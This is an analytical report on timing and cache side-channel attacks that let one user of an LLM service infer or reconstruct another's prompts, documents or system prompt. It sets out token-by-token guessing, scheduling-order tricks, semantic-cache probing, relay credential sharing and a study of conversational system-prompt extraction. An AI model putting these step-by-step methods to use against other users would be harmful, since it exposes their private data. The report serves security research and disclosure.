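Random routing reduces the attacker's cache hits, but it reduces honest customers' hits by the same factor. Providers that want the savings from caching therefore have a reason to route similar prompts together, which also sends the attacker's probe to the server holding the victim's text. Sun and Xiao didn't test a commercial service, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice.

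The attacker's chance of success also depends on how often the victim sends the same prompt. In their first test, Gu and colleagues had the victim send each prompt 25 times, in case the provider spread requests over several servers. By the same formula, if a service had ten servers and chose among them at random, 25 requests would leave a copy on any given server with a probability of 93%, compared with 10% for one request. A popular chatbot's system prompt is sent all day, so the server the attacker reaches is more likely to hold a copy of it than of a private question that somebody asks once.

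### Who has this access today?

Customers who call a provider directly have most of the abilities in the first table. They can choose the whole prompt, limit the output and often read the cached-token count. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep different organisations' prompt caches separate, so an attacker with a separate account can't find another organisation's entries.

A relay customer is in a better position to attack. The relay may put its customers in one cache domain while giving each an API that accepts any prompt and reports cached tokens. OpenRouter also lets customers choose the provider, so the attacker is less uncertain about where a probe will go. To test for a known text, this attacker doesn't need to know the scheduler or the hardware, or to flush the cache.

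Users of an ordinary application may also share a cache, but they can send and see only what the application allows. It may hide the token count, add its own text to every prompt and always write full answers. An attacker can still sometimes detect long documents under these limits. When Song and colleagues tested their document summariser on DeepSeek's API, the attacker treated any response that began within two seconds as a cache hit. The test also favoured the attacker because the victim had just uploaded half of the 200 documents on the attacker's list.

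Attacks that require the attacker to flush the cache on demand, know the scheduler or have a matching server remain mostly confined to the laboratory. Guessing a prompt token by token is also harder on a commercial service, because the same cache entry has to stay in place through many consecutive probes. Sun and colleagues had this problem in two live runs that compared eight possible continuations at a time. In each run, one wrong guess missed the cache when its known opening should have produced a hit, and their procedure had to abstain.

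## How can one customer read another's prompt from a shared cache?

To read another customer's prompt from a prefix cache, an attacker has to guess how it begins, send the guess as a request and check for a cache hit. Each attempt shows only whether the guess matched, so the attacker needs many attempts and a way to limit their number.

### The time saved by one token

Song and colleagues estimated the saving for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. The model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and the A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. A token that isn't in the cache therefore takes

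(2 × 7 billion operations) / (312 trillion operations per second) ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

For a cached token, the GPU only has to load the stored keys and values from its memory. The model has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number. The memory delivers 1.5 trillion bytes a second, so a cached token takes

(2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes) / (1.5 trillion bytes per second) ≈ 0.35 microseconds

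The cached token is nearly 130 times faster, but the attacker can observe only the difference between the two times, about 45 microseconds. Over a 12,000-token document, that difference adds up to more than half a second. The estimate assumes a GPU working at its full rated speed, so a real miss may take longer. The difference also grows with the model, and is roughly ten times as large per token for the 70-billion-parameter model in Song and colleagues' tests.

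Noise in the GPU and fluctuations in its power can hide a difference this small, so Song and colleagues compared each guess with a request that was sure to miss. In a test on 4,000 hits and 4,000 misses that differed only in the last token, a single comparison recognised 88% of the hits but also mistook 10% of the misses for hits. The 10% error rate on misses would ruin an attack because most guesses are wrong. An attacker who tried ten wrong tokens would, on average, accept one.

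Repeating the comparison helps because random errors tend to cancel out. Song and colleagues made ten comparisons for each guess and accepted it only if more than five looked like hits. This identified 99% of the hits and mistook 0.3% of the misses for hits. That false-positive rate is some 20 times the roughly 0.015% expected if the ten comparisons had been independent, so some disturbances probably lasted long enough to affect several readings in a row.

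### Guessing one token at a time

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are about 10^45 possible texts of ten tokens, far too many to try. But a prefix cache reuses everything up to the first difference, so the attacker can find the first token, keep it, and then look for the second. That takes at most 32,000 guesses per position, or 320,000 for all ten. A language model reduces the number much further by suggesting likely tokens first, such as "a" or "an" after "Imagine you are".

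Song and colleagues tried this on a chatbot that ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SGLang. They targeted their own 200 synthetic system prompts, using as the helper an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained for only a few hours. When a guess missed, the attacker halved that token's probability for the next round, and gave up after 80 failed attempts at one position.

The attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy. Each recovered token took 5.57 guesses on average, and each guess took 20 requests (ten pairs), so the total was about 111 requests per token. Song and colleagues put the cost per token at $0.001 to $0.16, depending on the model, at March 2025 prices. These totals seem to cover only the timed requests, not the ones that flush the cache.

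The attack recovered only short texts, averaging 11.58 tokens among the 100 prompts on which it worked best. The longest was 81 tokens of instructions for a travel-planning assistant, which took 513 guesses and 10,260 requests. Recovering long texts is difficult even with an 89% success rate, because each token depends on the ones before it. If every position had an independent 89% chance of success, the attacker would recover an average of about eight tokens before failing, and would recover 100 in a row less than once in 100,000 attempts. Song and colleagues attribute the limit to the helper model, since the timing test was rarely wrong. A better helper model or more attempts per position would therefore recover more text.

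The method also needs a cache that matches individual tokens, as SGLang's does. If a cache reuses only complete blocks of four tokens, the attacker has to guess all four at once, from about 10^18 combinations. Providers' minimum lengths for caching are a bigger obstacle, because the attacker must already know a long opening section of the prompt.

### Using the order of the answers

Wu and colleagues' PromptPeek attack exploits longest prefix match, SGLang's rule of prioritizing waiting requests with longer cache matches. One extra matching token is enough to move a request ahead of others, so the attacker only has to note the order in which answers arrive, not measure tiny delays.

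Suppose the victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are". A helper model suggests "a", "an" and "the" as the next token. The attacker adds each one to the recovered text and sends these three guesses between two batches of dummy requests, which end in a very unlikely token such as "%" instead. After the first dummies run, "Imagine you are %" is in the cache. If each word is one token, every dummy still waiting now matches four cached tokens. "Imagine you are an" also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache. The other two guesses match only three, so the server handles them last. If all three guesses come last, none was right.

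Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek with Llama 2 13B on SGLang, using one A100. The percentages below are averages over three sets of prompts: 180 from PromptBase, 153 that give the model a role and 1,000 short instructions. The last column gives the lowest and highest set averages.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Prompts recovered in full or in part | Share of the text recovered | Guesses per token |
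|---|---|---|---|---|
| The template | The user's input | 99% | 99% | 50–132 |
| The user's input and the model's answer | The template | 98% | 91% | 18–59 |
| Neither | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% | 126–212 |

The success rates are high partly because they include partially recovered prompts. Without prior knowledge, PromptPeek fully recovered 90% of the instructions and 78% of the role-playing prompts, but only 31% of the PromptBase prompts, which contain typos, emojis and unusual layouts. The number of guesses excludes the dummy requests, so the attacker would send more requests than that number.

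A few difficult tokens account for most of the guesses. When the attacker knew the template or the input, more than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses. But in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. When a user asked for a Turkish sentence to be translated, the attacker failed to find its first token in 1,200 guesses.

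Private details can be easier to recover than ordinary prose if the attacker knows where they appear in the prompt. One template asked for the user's sex, age, weight and height to calculate a body mass index, and PromptPeek recovered all four with 60 guesses. Partial recovery can also do harm. The attack recovered only the first part of a long budgeting prompt, but that part included the user's monthly income and spending on housing, food and insurance.

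The attacker also has to finish before the server evicts the victim's prompt from the cache. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, each user sent 40 requests every three hours. With up to 200 users (less than one request a second in total), the attacker recovered nearly all of each prompt. With more users, the attacker recovered less text because the extra traffic filled the GPU's memory sooner. A server that moves old cache entries to ordinary memory or disk gives the attacker more time, even when the GPU is busy.

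Sun and Xiao found that the usual default is now for servers to handle requests in order of arrival. On such a server, the attacker would have to go back to measuring delays.

### Better guesses

The number of plausible guesses matters as much as the quality of the signal. In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked a medical question-answering system that put users' inputs into a fixed prompt. They learned from public datasets which words tend to occur together, and used delays to estimate how many tokens of a request had matched, getting that length right 87% of the time. The attack recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases, but the exact description of the symptoms in only 13.5%. People can describe the same symptoms in many ways, while a disease usually has one of a limited number of names.

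Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OptiLeak*, trained the helper model for a particular field. They assume that the attacker knows roughly what the victim asks about, as a dishonest employee would on a hospital's private LLM server. They first trained the helper on questions and answers from the field. Then they looked for "hard tokens", which are correct next tokens that the helper ranked far down its list of suggestions. For example, after "Patient presents", it ranked "skin" 478th. They paired each hard token with the helper's incorrect top suggestion and trained the helper to rank the correct token higher.

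The attack again used SGLang with longest prefix match. The table shows the average number of requests per token for a 3-billion-parameter helper model. MedQA has medical exam questions, PubMedQA covers biomedical research, and FinanceBench covers companies' finances.

| Victim's questions | Untrained helper | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other medical dataset | Trained on FinanceBench |
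|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 240.81 | 19.29 | Not reported | Same as second column |
| MedQA | 41.99 | 21.60 | 30.27 | 51.90 |
| PubMedQA | 628.50 | 208.72 | 484.42 | 966.59 |

Training reduced the number of requests needed per token on FinanceBench by a factor of about 12.5. With a limit of 1,000 requests per question, the untrained helper recovered 2% of the FinanceBench questions and the trained one recovered 90%. On PubMedQA, the recovery rate rose from 3% to only 31%. Almost all of the improvement on FinanceBench came from the first stage, which alone brought the number down to 20.81 requests per token, so an attacker needs little more than a good collection of similar questions.

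Training the helper on a poor collection of questions can be worse than not training it. A helper trained on financial questions needed 54% more requests on PubMedQA than an untrained one. The 3-billion-parameter helper needed fewer requests per token than the 14-billion-parameter one on all three datasets. The best results come from training and testing on the same dataset, whose questions may resemble one another more than real users' questions do. Wang and colleagues still make a convincing case that earlier request counts are not a safe lower limit.

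### Finding a topic in a semantic cache

A semantic cache compares whole questions by meaning, so the attacker has to write a complete question on a suspected topic and check whether a similar one is in the cache, rather than work through a prompt token by token. The attacker can easily detect a hit from the timing, because a stored answer comes back within a fraction of a second while a miss can take several seconds, but it is harder to tell what the hit means.

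Song and colleagues built a chatbot with LangChain, a toolkit for LLM applications, and GPTCache at its default settings. The attacker tried to link a name to a medical condition, such as Alice to heart disease. In each round, the victim sent one request that contained both the name and the condition, in varying words, and four other requests. Song and colleagues tested each type of request 500 times.

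| Victim's request | Counted as a match with one probe | Counted as a match with five probes |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, same condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| Same name, different condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Different name, same condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The five probes were different wordings of the question, and the attacker counted a hit on any of them as a match. Using more wordings covers more of the ways the victim might have phrased the question, but it also creates more chances for a false match. In a prefix cache, by contrast, the attacker takes ten readings of the same guess to average out noise.

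Song and colleagues report average false-positive rates of 4.5% with one probe and 5.6% with five. These averages are low partly because two of the victim's four other requests in each round were unrelated to the topic. The attacker is most likely to be wrong about Alice's condition, which is what they want to learn. Suppose only 10 of 100 requests about patients named Alice concern heart disease, and the attacker probes after each request. Using one probe each time would produce about eight correct matches and ten false ones, while using five would produce nine or ten correct matches and about 14 false ones. A match would still be strong evidence that somebody had asked about Alice.

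In a legal consultation service with a semantic cache, Zheng and colleagues recovered the meaning of users' questions at rates between 43% and 100%, depending on the kind of question. The attacks relied on response delays, but the stored answer returned by a cache hit may also contain details the attacker didn't guess.

### Caches that reuse document passages

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. An ordinary prefix cache can't reuse those documents when different private text comes before them, but LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, can reuse stored passages, or chunks, wherever they appear. The server must recompute some of a passage's keys and values when it reuses the passage in a new place.

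SpliceLeak, a 2026 attack by Sun and colleagues, exploits the time this work takes. The attacker must share a server with the victim and know or guess which document the victim's prompt contains. The simplest version only detects whether that document is in the cache. With a context of 16,000 tokens, a hit took 7.66 seconds on average and a miss took 8.12. The difference was statistically significant over 30 measurements, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.025).

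In the full attack, the attacker first estimates the length of the private text in front of the document from the processing time, which rose by about 38.6 milliseconds for each complete chunk of 256 tokens and 0.13 milliseconds for each token left over. The attacker then recovers the private text backwards, starting with the token next to the document. Each probe consists of filler, one guessed token and the document. According to Sun and colleagues, a correct guess lets the server skip some of the recomputation and so answer sooner.

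Sun and colleagues tested the second stage with Qwen2.5-7B by recovering the last ten tokens of 50 hidden templates and 15 private questions. The attack found every token, with a typical time difference of 104 milliseconds. It chose each token from 21 candidates and probed each candidate three times, for 63 requests per token. The test always included the right token among the candidates, so the 100% success rate measures how well the attacker can recognise a correct token, not how often a helper model would suggest it. The researchers acknowledge that free-form questions might require 100 or more candidates per token.

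The second stage also depends on filler of exactly the right length, but the first stage measured that length only to within 30 tokens. And it isn't obvious why one matching token should save so much work when different filler precedes it, since a passage's keys and values depend on all the earlier text. In a separate test, the attacker knew the victim's template and picked the right medical condition from five options in all 60 cases. But a correct guess in that test completed an exact match from the start of the prompt, which an ordinary prefix cache could also reveal. SpliceLeak gives good reason to examine chunk caches closely, but the evidence that it can recover unknown text is weaker than its success rates suggest.

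### Asking the model instead

An attacker who only wants a chatbot's system prompt may not need a shared cache. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was given 28 conversational tactics and used them to question 41 commercial models. The agent obtained a description of the system prompt from every model, and for 33 of them it needed only one request. The coding tool Claude Code disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions when the researchers asked for them. At 111 timed requests per token, recovering that much text from a cache would take about 777,000 requests, even if the helper model never got stuck.

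Descriptions obtained this way are often inexact. Only 2% of the prompts came out word for word, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles. Zheng and colleagues had no original to compare with for most models, so they counted an attempt as successful if repeated answers agreed closely enough. But a model can give consistent answers about instructions that don't exist, and 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer. The method did hold up where they could check it. The prompt extracted from Grok, whose developer had published the original, scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning.

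Telling a model to keep its instructions secret doesn't help much. In tests on four models with known prompts, a simple instruction not to reveal them reduced the similarity score by 6% on average, and a detailed warning about the tactics reduced it by 18%. Neither instruction would affect a timing attack, because the server reuses cached work regardless of the model's output.

Timing can also confirm a prompt's exact wording, since a single different token ends the match. This matters to somebody who wants to copy a carefully written prompt. Most importantly, a shared cache can expose other users' prompts, which an attacker normally can't get by questioning the chatbot. A chatbot can repeat its own system prompt because that text is part of its conversation with the attacker, but another customer's question normally isn't.

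## Why does separating customer accounts not protect the users of one application?

An attacker can read a prefix cache only if their requests reach the same cache as the victim's. In 2024 this was possible on several commercial services, even between separate accounts. The major providers now prevent this by separating caches by account, but all the users of an application normally share one account.

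### Three levels of sharing

Gu and colleagues define a user as one person with their own login for the API. An organisation contains many users, with one billing system and an owner who decides who belongs. A provider can then share its cache at one of three levels:

- **Per-user:** a request can hit only entries that the same user created.
- **Per-organisation:** a request can hit entries that anyone in the same organisation created.
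- **Global:** a request can hit entries that anyone on the service created.

Gu and colleagues see no privacy risk in per-user caching and the greatest risk in global caching. They use "user" to mean someone with a login at the provider, such as the developer of an airline's chatbot. A traveller who types a question into the chatbot has no such login, so none of their three levels of cache sharing describes the traveller.

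Finding out which level of cache sharing a provider uses requires two accounts. In August 2024, Song and colleagues sent prompts to 11 services and then repeated them. Seven services answered the repeats faster. This showed that they cached prompts, but it didn't show whose cached prompts a customer's request could match.

### How Gu and colleagues tested providers

Gu and colleagues used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. They tested for per-organisation caching with two users in the same organisation, and for global caching with two users in different organisations. They assumed that the victim's requests don't affect how fast the service answers the attacker, then looked for evidence strong enough to reject that assumption.

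The experiment compared two procedures, using prompts of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces (5,000 tokens). To produce a cache miss, the attacker sent a new random prompt and timed the response. To produce a cache hit, the victim sent a random prompt 1 to 25 times, and the attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The chance that two random prompts begin with the same 15 letters is less than 1 in 10^25, so a hit almost certainly came from the victim's request.

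They collected 250 times from each procedure, in random order so that changes in the server's load would affect both. They then applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same distribution. For every time t, the test compares the share of answers that had arrived by then under each procedure, and it takes the largest gap:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

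If 60% of answers arrived within half a second in the hit procedure but only 30% did in the miss procedure, D would be at least 0.30. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if caching had no effect. With 250 response times in each set, it is roughly exp(−250 × D²).

Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10^-8, which takes a gap of about 27 percentage points. A gap of 11 points would have met the more usual threshold of 0.05, but testing 17 providers at that threshold would produce about one false alarm even if none of them cached anything. They used an even stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test on the same service.

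Each provider went through up to four stages of testing, advancing only if the previous stage had detected caching. The first stage tested whether a user could get a cache hit by repeating their own prompt exactly, the second whether a shared opening was enough, the third whether a colleague could get a hit, and the fourth whether a stranger could. A test with 25 victim requests per sample used about 34 million tokens, but cost only $1.69 to $8.44 on the cheap chat models chosen for it.

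### What they found in 2024

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers and global cache sharing at seven of those: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation.

OpenAI is on the list only because of an embedding model. The cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini was shared only within an organisation, as OpenAI had documented. On most of the services, the test needed only one request from the victim to detect caching. It needed 25 for the embedding models at OpenAI and Azure, possibly because those services spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

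The results for the other nine providers are less informative. One of them, DeepSeek, reported cached tokens in its responses, so Gu and colleagues knew they had produced cache hits, but the response times showed no significant difference. Other providers with no detectable difference may also have had caches.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped global cache sharing on its embedding model. Some changes were to documentation, so that count doesn't show how many of the seven stopped sharing caches between customers.

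### Where providers draw the boundary now

The table lists the boundaries stated in providers' documentation, with the date of each statement. Its entries for the large clouds come from Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock prompt caching* and Microsoft's page on prompt caching in Azure OpenAI. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes an option for dividing an account's cache among its end users.

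| Service | Requests that can share cached prompts | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Those from one organisation, within one processing region | 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS, Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Those from one workspace | 5 December 2026 |
| Claude on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, according to Anthropic | Those from one organisation | 5 December 2026 |
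| Gemini on Google Cloud | Those from one project | 30 October 2026 |
| Gemini developer API, according to Google | Those from one project | 15 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek API, according to DeepSeek | Those from one account | August 2024 |
| DeepSeek API with end-user labels, according to DeepSeek | Those with the same label in one account | 26 November 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Azure, according to Microsoft | Those from one Azure subscription, a billing unit within a company's account | 28 May 2026 |
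| Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS | Those from one AWS account | 3 July 2026 |

None of these services documents a cache that strangers with separate accounts can share. But a developer with several products may still need to keep their caches apart. Separate workspaces do this on Anthropic's own API, but the developer can't rely on them on Bedrock. Anthropic gives the boundary on Bedrock as the organisation, while AWS gives it as the account. The two terms may mean the same thing, but a company with several AWS accounts should check.

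In their 2026 KeyPooling study, Sun and colleagues tested some of the cache boundaries between identities, workspaces and teams at three unnamed providers. At the first, two simulated customers could hit each other's cache entries in all five trials when they used the same provider identity, and in none of five when they used separate ones. At the second, a prompt cached in one workspace produced no hit in another. At the third, one team's request showed 832 more cached tokens than the background level of 128 after another team had sent the same text. Sun and colleagues treat this only as an association, because both teams' requests carried the same conversation identifier, which the experiment didn't vary.

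### One account, many users

Suppose two law firms subscribe to an application that summarises contracts. The first firm uploads a draft merger agreement. The application puts its instructions in front of the text and sends the prompt to the provider with its own API key. The provider caches the prompt for the application's organisation.

An hour later, the second firm uploads the same draft. The application adds the same instructions and uses the same API key. The provider searches the cache entries of the application's organisation and finds the one that the first firm's upload created. The answer may start sooner, and the provider charges less for the cached tokens.

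The provider's separation worked as documented, because no other organisation could have hit that cache entry. The firms have separate logins and bills with the application, but not with the provider. The provider sees one organisation sending the same long prompt twice, which is what caching is meant to make cheaper.

Per-user caching at the provider wouldn't help the two law firms, because both reach the provider as the same API user. Gu and colleagues recommend it as a complete protection, but it is one only for people who have their own logins at the provider.

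DeepSeek is the clearest example. When it introduced its cache in August 2024, it promised that "Each user's cache is isolated and logically invisible to others". Gu and colleagues confirmed this using the cached-token counts. Song and colleagues still detected other people's documents on DeepSeek, because their attacker and victim used the same application, which had one DeepSeek account. The results are consistent because DeepSeek's "user" was the account holder. A developer could easily have read the promise as covering the application's own users.

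The usual advice for saving money with prompt caching also makes cache matches between end users more likely. OpenAI recommends putting stable instructions and shared reference material first and user-specific content last. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* describes a chatbot that accepts document uploads as a typical use of caching. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* uses a series of questions about one financial report as its example. The advice makes sense when one person asks all the questions, but the cache works just as well when a second person uploads the same report.

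OpenAI now warns developers about "cache-hit probing" between users of the same application, and both OpenAI and DeepSeek accept labels that separate those users. The developer has to send the labels because the provider cannot otherwise tell which end user sent a request. If a relay uses its own credentials, its customers are in the same position as the law firms.

A developer who runs an open model on their own server may have no boundary at all. By default, the common serving programs match prompts by their tokens, regardless of who sent them. In *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs*, obormot (2026) tested this on a rented GPU running vLLM with a small model. The victim repeatedly sent a system prompt of 619 tokens, and the attacker tried five candidates once each. All were padded to about the same length, because a short miss can take less time than a long hit. The right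 candidate took 76 milliseconds and the others took 133 to 136. The test was a single comparison on a lightly loaded server, so it shows that the default settings allow the leak but not how reliably an attacker could exploit it on a busy server.

### Detecting another user's document

Song and colleagues tested this on the document summariser they had built on DeepSeek's API. All of the summariser's users shared one DeepSeek account. The summariser extracted the text from an uploaded PDF and sent it to DeepSeek's chat model in a user message.

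They first measured response times for 200 documents of about 12,000, 18,000 or 24,000 tokens. Responses were consistently fast for cached documents of every length, but slowed with length for uncached ones. They counted any response faster than two seconds as a cache hit.

The attacker wanted to know which of these 200 documents the victim had uploaded. The test had two parts:

- The victim uploaded 100 of the documents. The attacker then uploaded all 200, once each, and Song and colleagues counted how many of the victim's 100 the attacker detected.
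- The victim uploaded 100 documents that weren't on the attacker's list. The attacker uploaded all 200 again, and any hit was a false positive.

Over five runs of the sequence, the reported accuracy averaged 89% and the false-positive rate averaged 5%. The attacker's uploads from the first part must have left the cache on their own before the second part, because otherwise nearly all the documents would have produced hits.

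The word "accuracy" is ambiguous here. The description of the test suggests that 89% is the detection rate, the share of the victim's documents that the attacker found. If 89% were instead the share of answers that were correct across an equal mix of sent and unsent documents, the detection rate would be 83%, because (83% + 95%) / 2 = 89%. The calculations below use 89%, but using 83% would hardly change them.

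This test avoids many of the objections to prompt reconstruction. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token from real services and couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. They also considered Song and colleagues' laboratory attack on system prompts unlikely to be a real threat, because it ran without network delay and required the attacker to clear the cache. The document attack worked over the internet with one upload per document and without clearing the cache, but the attacker needed a complete copy of each document beforehand.

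### How much a hit proves

The attacker sees a hit and wants to know how likely it is that somebody really uploaded the document. This depends on how common such uploads were to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate. If p is the share of the attacker's candidate documents that somebody recently uploaded, the probability that a hit is right is

P(uploaded | hit) = 0.89p / (0.89p + 0.05(1 − p))

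The first term in the denominator counts correct hits and the second counts false ones. The table applies the formula to 10,000 candidate documents.

| Documents uploaded | Correct hits | False hits | Chance that a hit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 4,450 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 890 | 450 | 66% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 (one in a thousand) | 9 | 500 | 2% |

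In Song and colleagues' test, the victim had uploaded half of the candidate documents, and a hit was correct about 95% of the time. If the victim had uploaded only one in a hundred, about five out of six hits would be false. The attack itself would be no worse, but many more documents that were never uploaded could cause a false hit.

A hit that is right 15% of the time can still be useful. Before the attack, each document had a 1% chance of being among those uploaded. Afterwards, the attacker has a shortlist of 584 documents that contains 89 of the 100 uploaded. The attacker may also have good reason to suspect a particular document beforehand. If they know that a rival firm uses the application and received a certain contract that morning, the chance that the contract was uploaded is already higher than 1%.

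The attacker can't easily check a doubtful hit by probing again, because the first probe puts the document in the cache. A second account with the application wouldn't help if it shared the same cache. The attacker could wait for their own entry to expire, but by then the victim's would normally have expired too. The wait could also be long, since DeepSeek said in June 2026 that unused entries usually last a few hours to a few days.

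False positives would be much rarer if the application showed its users the provider's cached-token counts, which network delays don't affect. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, a hit would be right 90% of the time even if only one document in a hundred had been uploaded. A developer who displays token usage to be open about costs could therefore make this attack more reliable.

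### Who uploaded it?

Even a correct hit doesn't identify the sender or show how many people uploaded the document. It also doesn't reveal what they asked about it unless the attacker guesses that text too.

How well this protects a user depends on how many others could have sent the document. If 1,000 firms were equally likely to have uploaded it, a hit would leave each with a 0.1% chance of being the sender. If there were only two such firms, each would have a 50% chance, and if there were only one, the hit would identify it. These figures assume that the hit is correct and that exactly one firm uploaded the document.

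A large number of registered users may not hide who created a cache entry, because only people who used the application within the entry's lifetime could have created it. An application with thousands of customers may have only a handful active late on a Sunday evening, and only some of those would have had access to the document. Specialised applications are especially exposed because their users tend to be competitors with overlapping files. A tool for aircraft-leasing lawyers might have a dozen client firms, several of them working on opposite sides of the same deal.

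An attacker can also combine hits to narrow down their source. Suppose one tender document went to eight companies and another to six, and only one company received both. If both documents produce hits in the same hour, that company is the likely source, though two different companies could also have caused them.

A small user base makes the attack harder in one way. Fewer users upload fewer documents, so when an attacker tries a long list of documents without suspecting any in particular, a larger share of the hits will be false. The risk is greatest for a user of a small application when the attacker has a specific document and a good idea of who received it.

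### What remains unmeasured in real applications

Song and colleagues built the application, chose the documents and controlled both users. Their test shows that an application can follow a provider's guidelines and still leak in this way, but not how many real applications do. Finding that out would require counting how many applications use a single key for everyone, and how many of those label their users' requests.

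The base rate in real use is also unknown. Estimating it would require an application's upload records, or at least the share of documents that two or more unrelated users upload within one cache lifetime. That share could be tiny for a general chatbot. It is probably higher for a service that summarises court filings or company reports, but those documents are often public, so a cache hit is weaker evidence of who sent them.

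In the test, the attacker had the same PDF files as the victim, but in practice their copies may not match. Confidential drafts often have the recipient's name or a version number on the first page, and a prefix match ends at the first difference. Software can also extract different text from two PDF files that look identical. Either difference would protect the victim, but the developer couldn't count on it.

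It's also unclear how long a document has to be to be detectable through timing. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference on DeepSeek with 5,000-token prompts, but Song and colleagues found a clear one with documents of 12,000 tokens or more. Length may explain this, but so may the date or the load on DeepSeek's servers, since the two teams ran separate experiments. If length is the reason, a two-page medical letter would be much harder to detect than a long contract. On three other services, Gu and colleagues found cache hits about as easy to recognise at 1,000 tokens as at 5,000, so a limit measured on one provider may not hold on another.

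Timing can also change without announcement. Song and colleagues measured a timing difference on GPT-4o mini in August 2024, but by late December it was no longer stable, although OpenAI's API still reported cache hits. Since the document test, DeepSeek has replaced its models and revised how it stores cached prompts. The 89% figure therefore describes one application at one time, and finding the current rate would require repeating the test.

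A repeat of the experiment should include the labels that now separate end users. OpenAI tells developers that changing the label between requests can make the usage report show a miss "without a physical cache miss". If the server still reuses the stored work then, the second law firm would see zero cached tokens but might still get its summary sooner. Researchers could test this by having two users with different labels submit the same long document, as long as they recorded response times as well as token counts.

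## What happens when a relay sends many customers' requests through its own credentials?

A relay's customers have separate keys, balances and bills, but if the relay replaces their keys with its own upstream credential, the provider treats them as one customer, like the two law firms that used one application. Suppose two rival developers, Alice and Bob, buy credit from the same relay. If Bob sends a long text that Alice sent ten minutes earlier, the provider may find it in the cache, and the relay then passes the cached-token count on to Bob.

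A relay can keep customers apart in the caches it runs itself. According to OpenRouter's *Response caching*, OpenRouter stores complete answers separately for each API key, so even two keys in one account don't share entries. The provider's prompt cache is separate. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains that OpenRouter tries to send later requests in a conversation to the same provider and reports cached tokens in every response. The page doesn't mention whether different customers share a provider's cache.

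### Three providers, six configurations

Fahey tested this between 12 November and 8 December 2025, using one model each at Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI. The CacheProbe tests sent requests to each provider directly, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's own credentials (the default), and through OpenRouter with the customer's provider key (BYOK). Fahey tested each route with one account as both victim and attacker, and again with two separate accounts.

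In each trial, the victim sent a prompt of 4,096 random tokens, and the attacker then sent one that began with the same 3,891 tokens. Fahey collected 250 pairs of hits and misses per configuration and looked for two signs of caching: a difference in time to first token, tested at Gu and colleagues' threshold of p < 10^-8, and the cached-token count. The table shows which signs appeared.

| Route | Accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
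|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One | Timing, token count | Timing | Token count |
| Direct | Two | None | None | None |
| OpenRouter's credentials | One | Token count | Timing | Token count |
| OpenRouter's credentials | Two | Token count (100%) | Timing | Token count (4.8%) |
| Customers' own keys | One | Token count | Timing, token count | Token count |
| Customers' own keys | Two | None | None | None |

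All three providers kept different accounts' caches separate when Fahey called them directly, but none did so through OpenRouter's default route. At Groq, every response that included a cached-token count showed a hit on the other customer's text. At Fireworks, cache hits took 0.386 seconds on average and misses took 0.428, a small but very consistent difference (p = 4 × 10^-15).

At Groq, a timing test gave a p-value of 0.002 for two OpenRouter customers, who shared a cache, and 0.008 for two direct accounts, which showed no cached tokens. An attacker who could see only response times would have had trouble telling the two situations apart.

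The OpenAI result is harder to interpret. About 12 of 250 requests (4.8%) hit the cache, and random prompts of this length can't match by accident, so the cache wasn't fully separated between customers. But this rate fell short of Fahey's rule for the token count, which required hits on more than half of requests. Requests from the same OpenRouter customer did pass that rule, which suggests that something still distinguished customers most of the time. The results fit at least two explanations: OpenRouter may have used several OpenAI accounts, or it may have sent a value for each customer that steered their requests to different machines. OpenAI says that such a value influences routing on its older models, including the one Fahey tested.

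When customers used their own provider API keys (BYOK), the sharing between them disappeared at all three providers. BYOK requests still pass through OpenRouter, so Fahey concluded that OpenRouter's shared credentials caused the leak.

Fahey told OpenRouter about the findings on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper on 12 December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation but received no response.

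### A test with four requests

Switching to bring-your-own-key (BYOK) changes the credential, but it may also change the capacity a request draws on, the queue it waits in or the route it takes. In their KeyPooling study, published in August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested which of these changes matters. Their test needs only four requests and uses the cached-token count instead of measuring delays.

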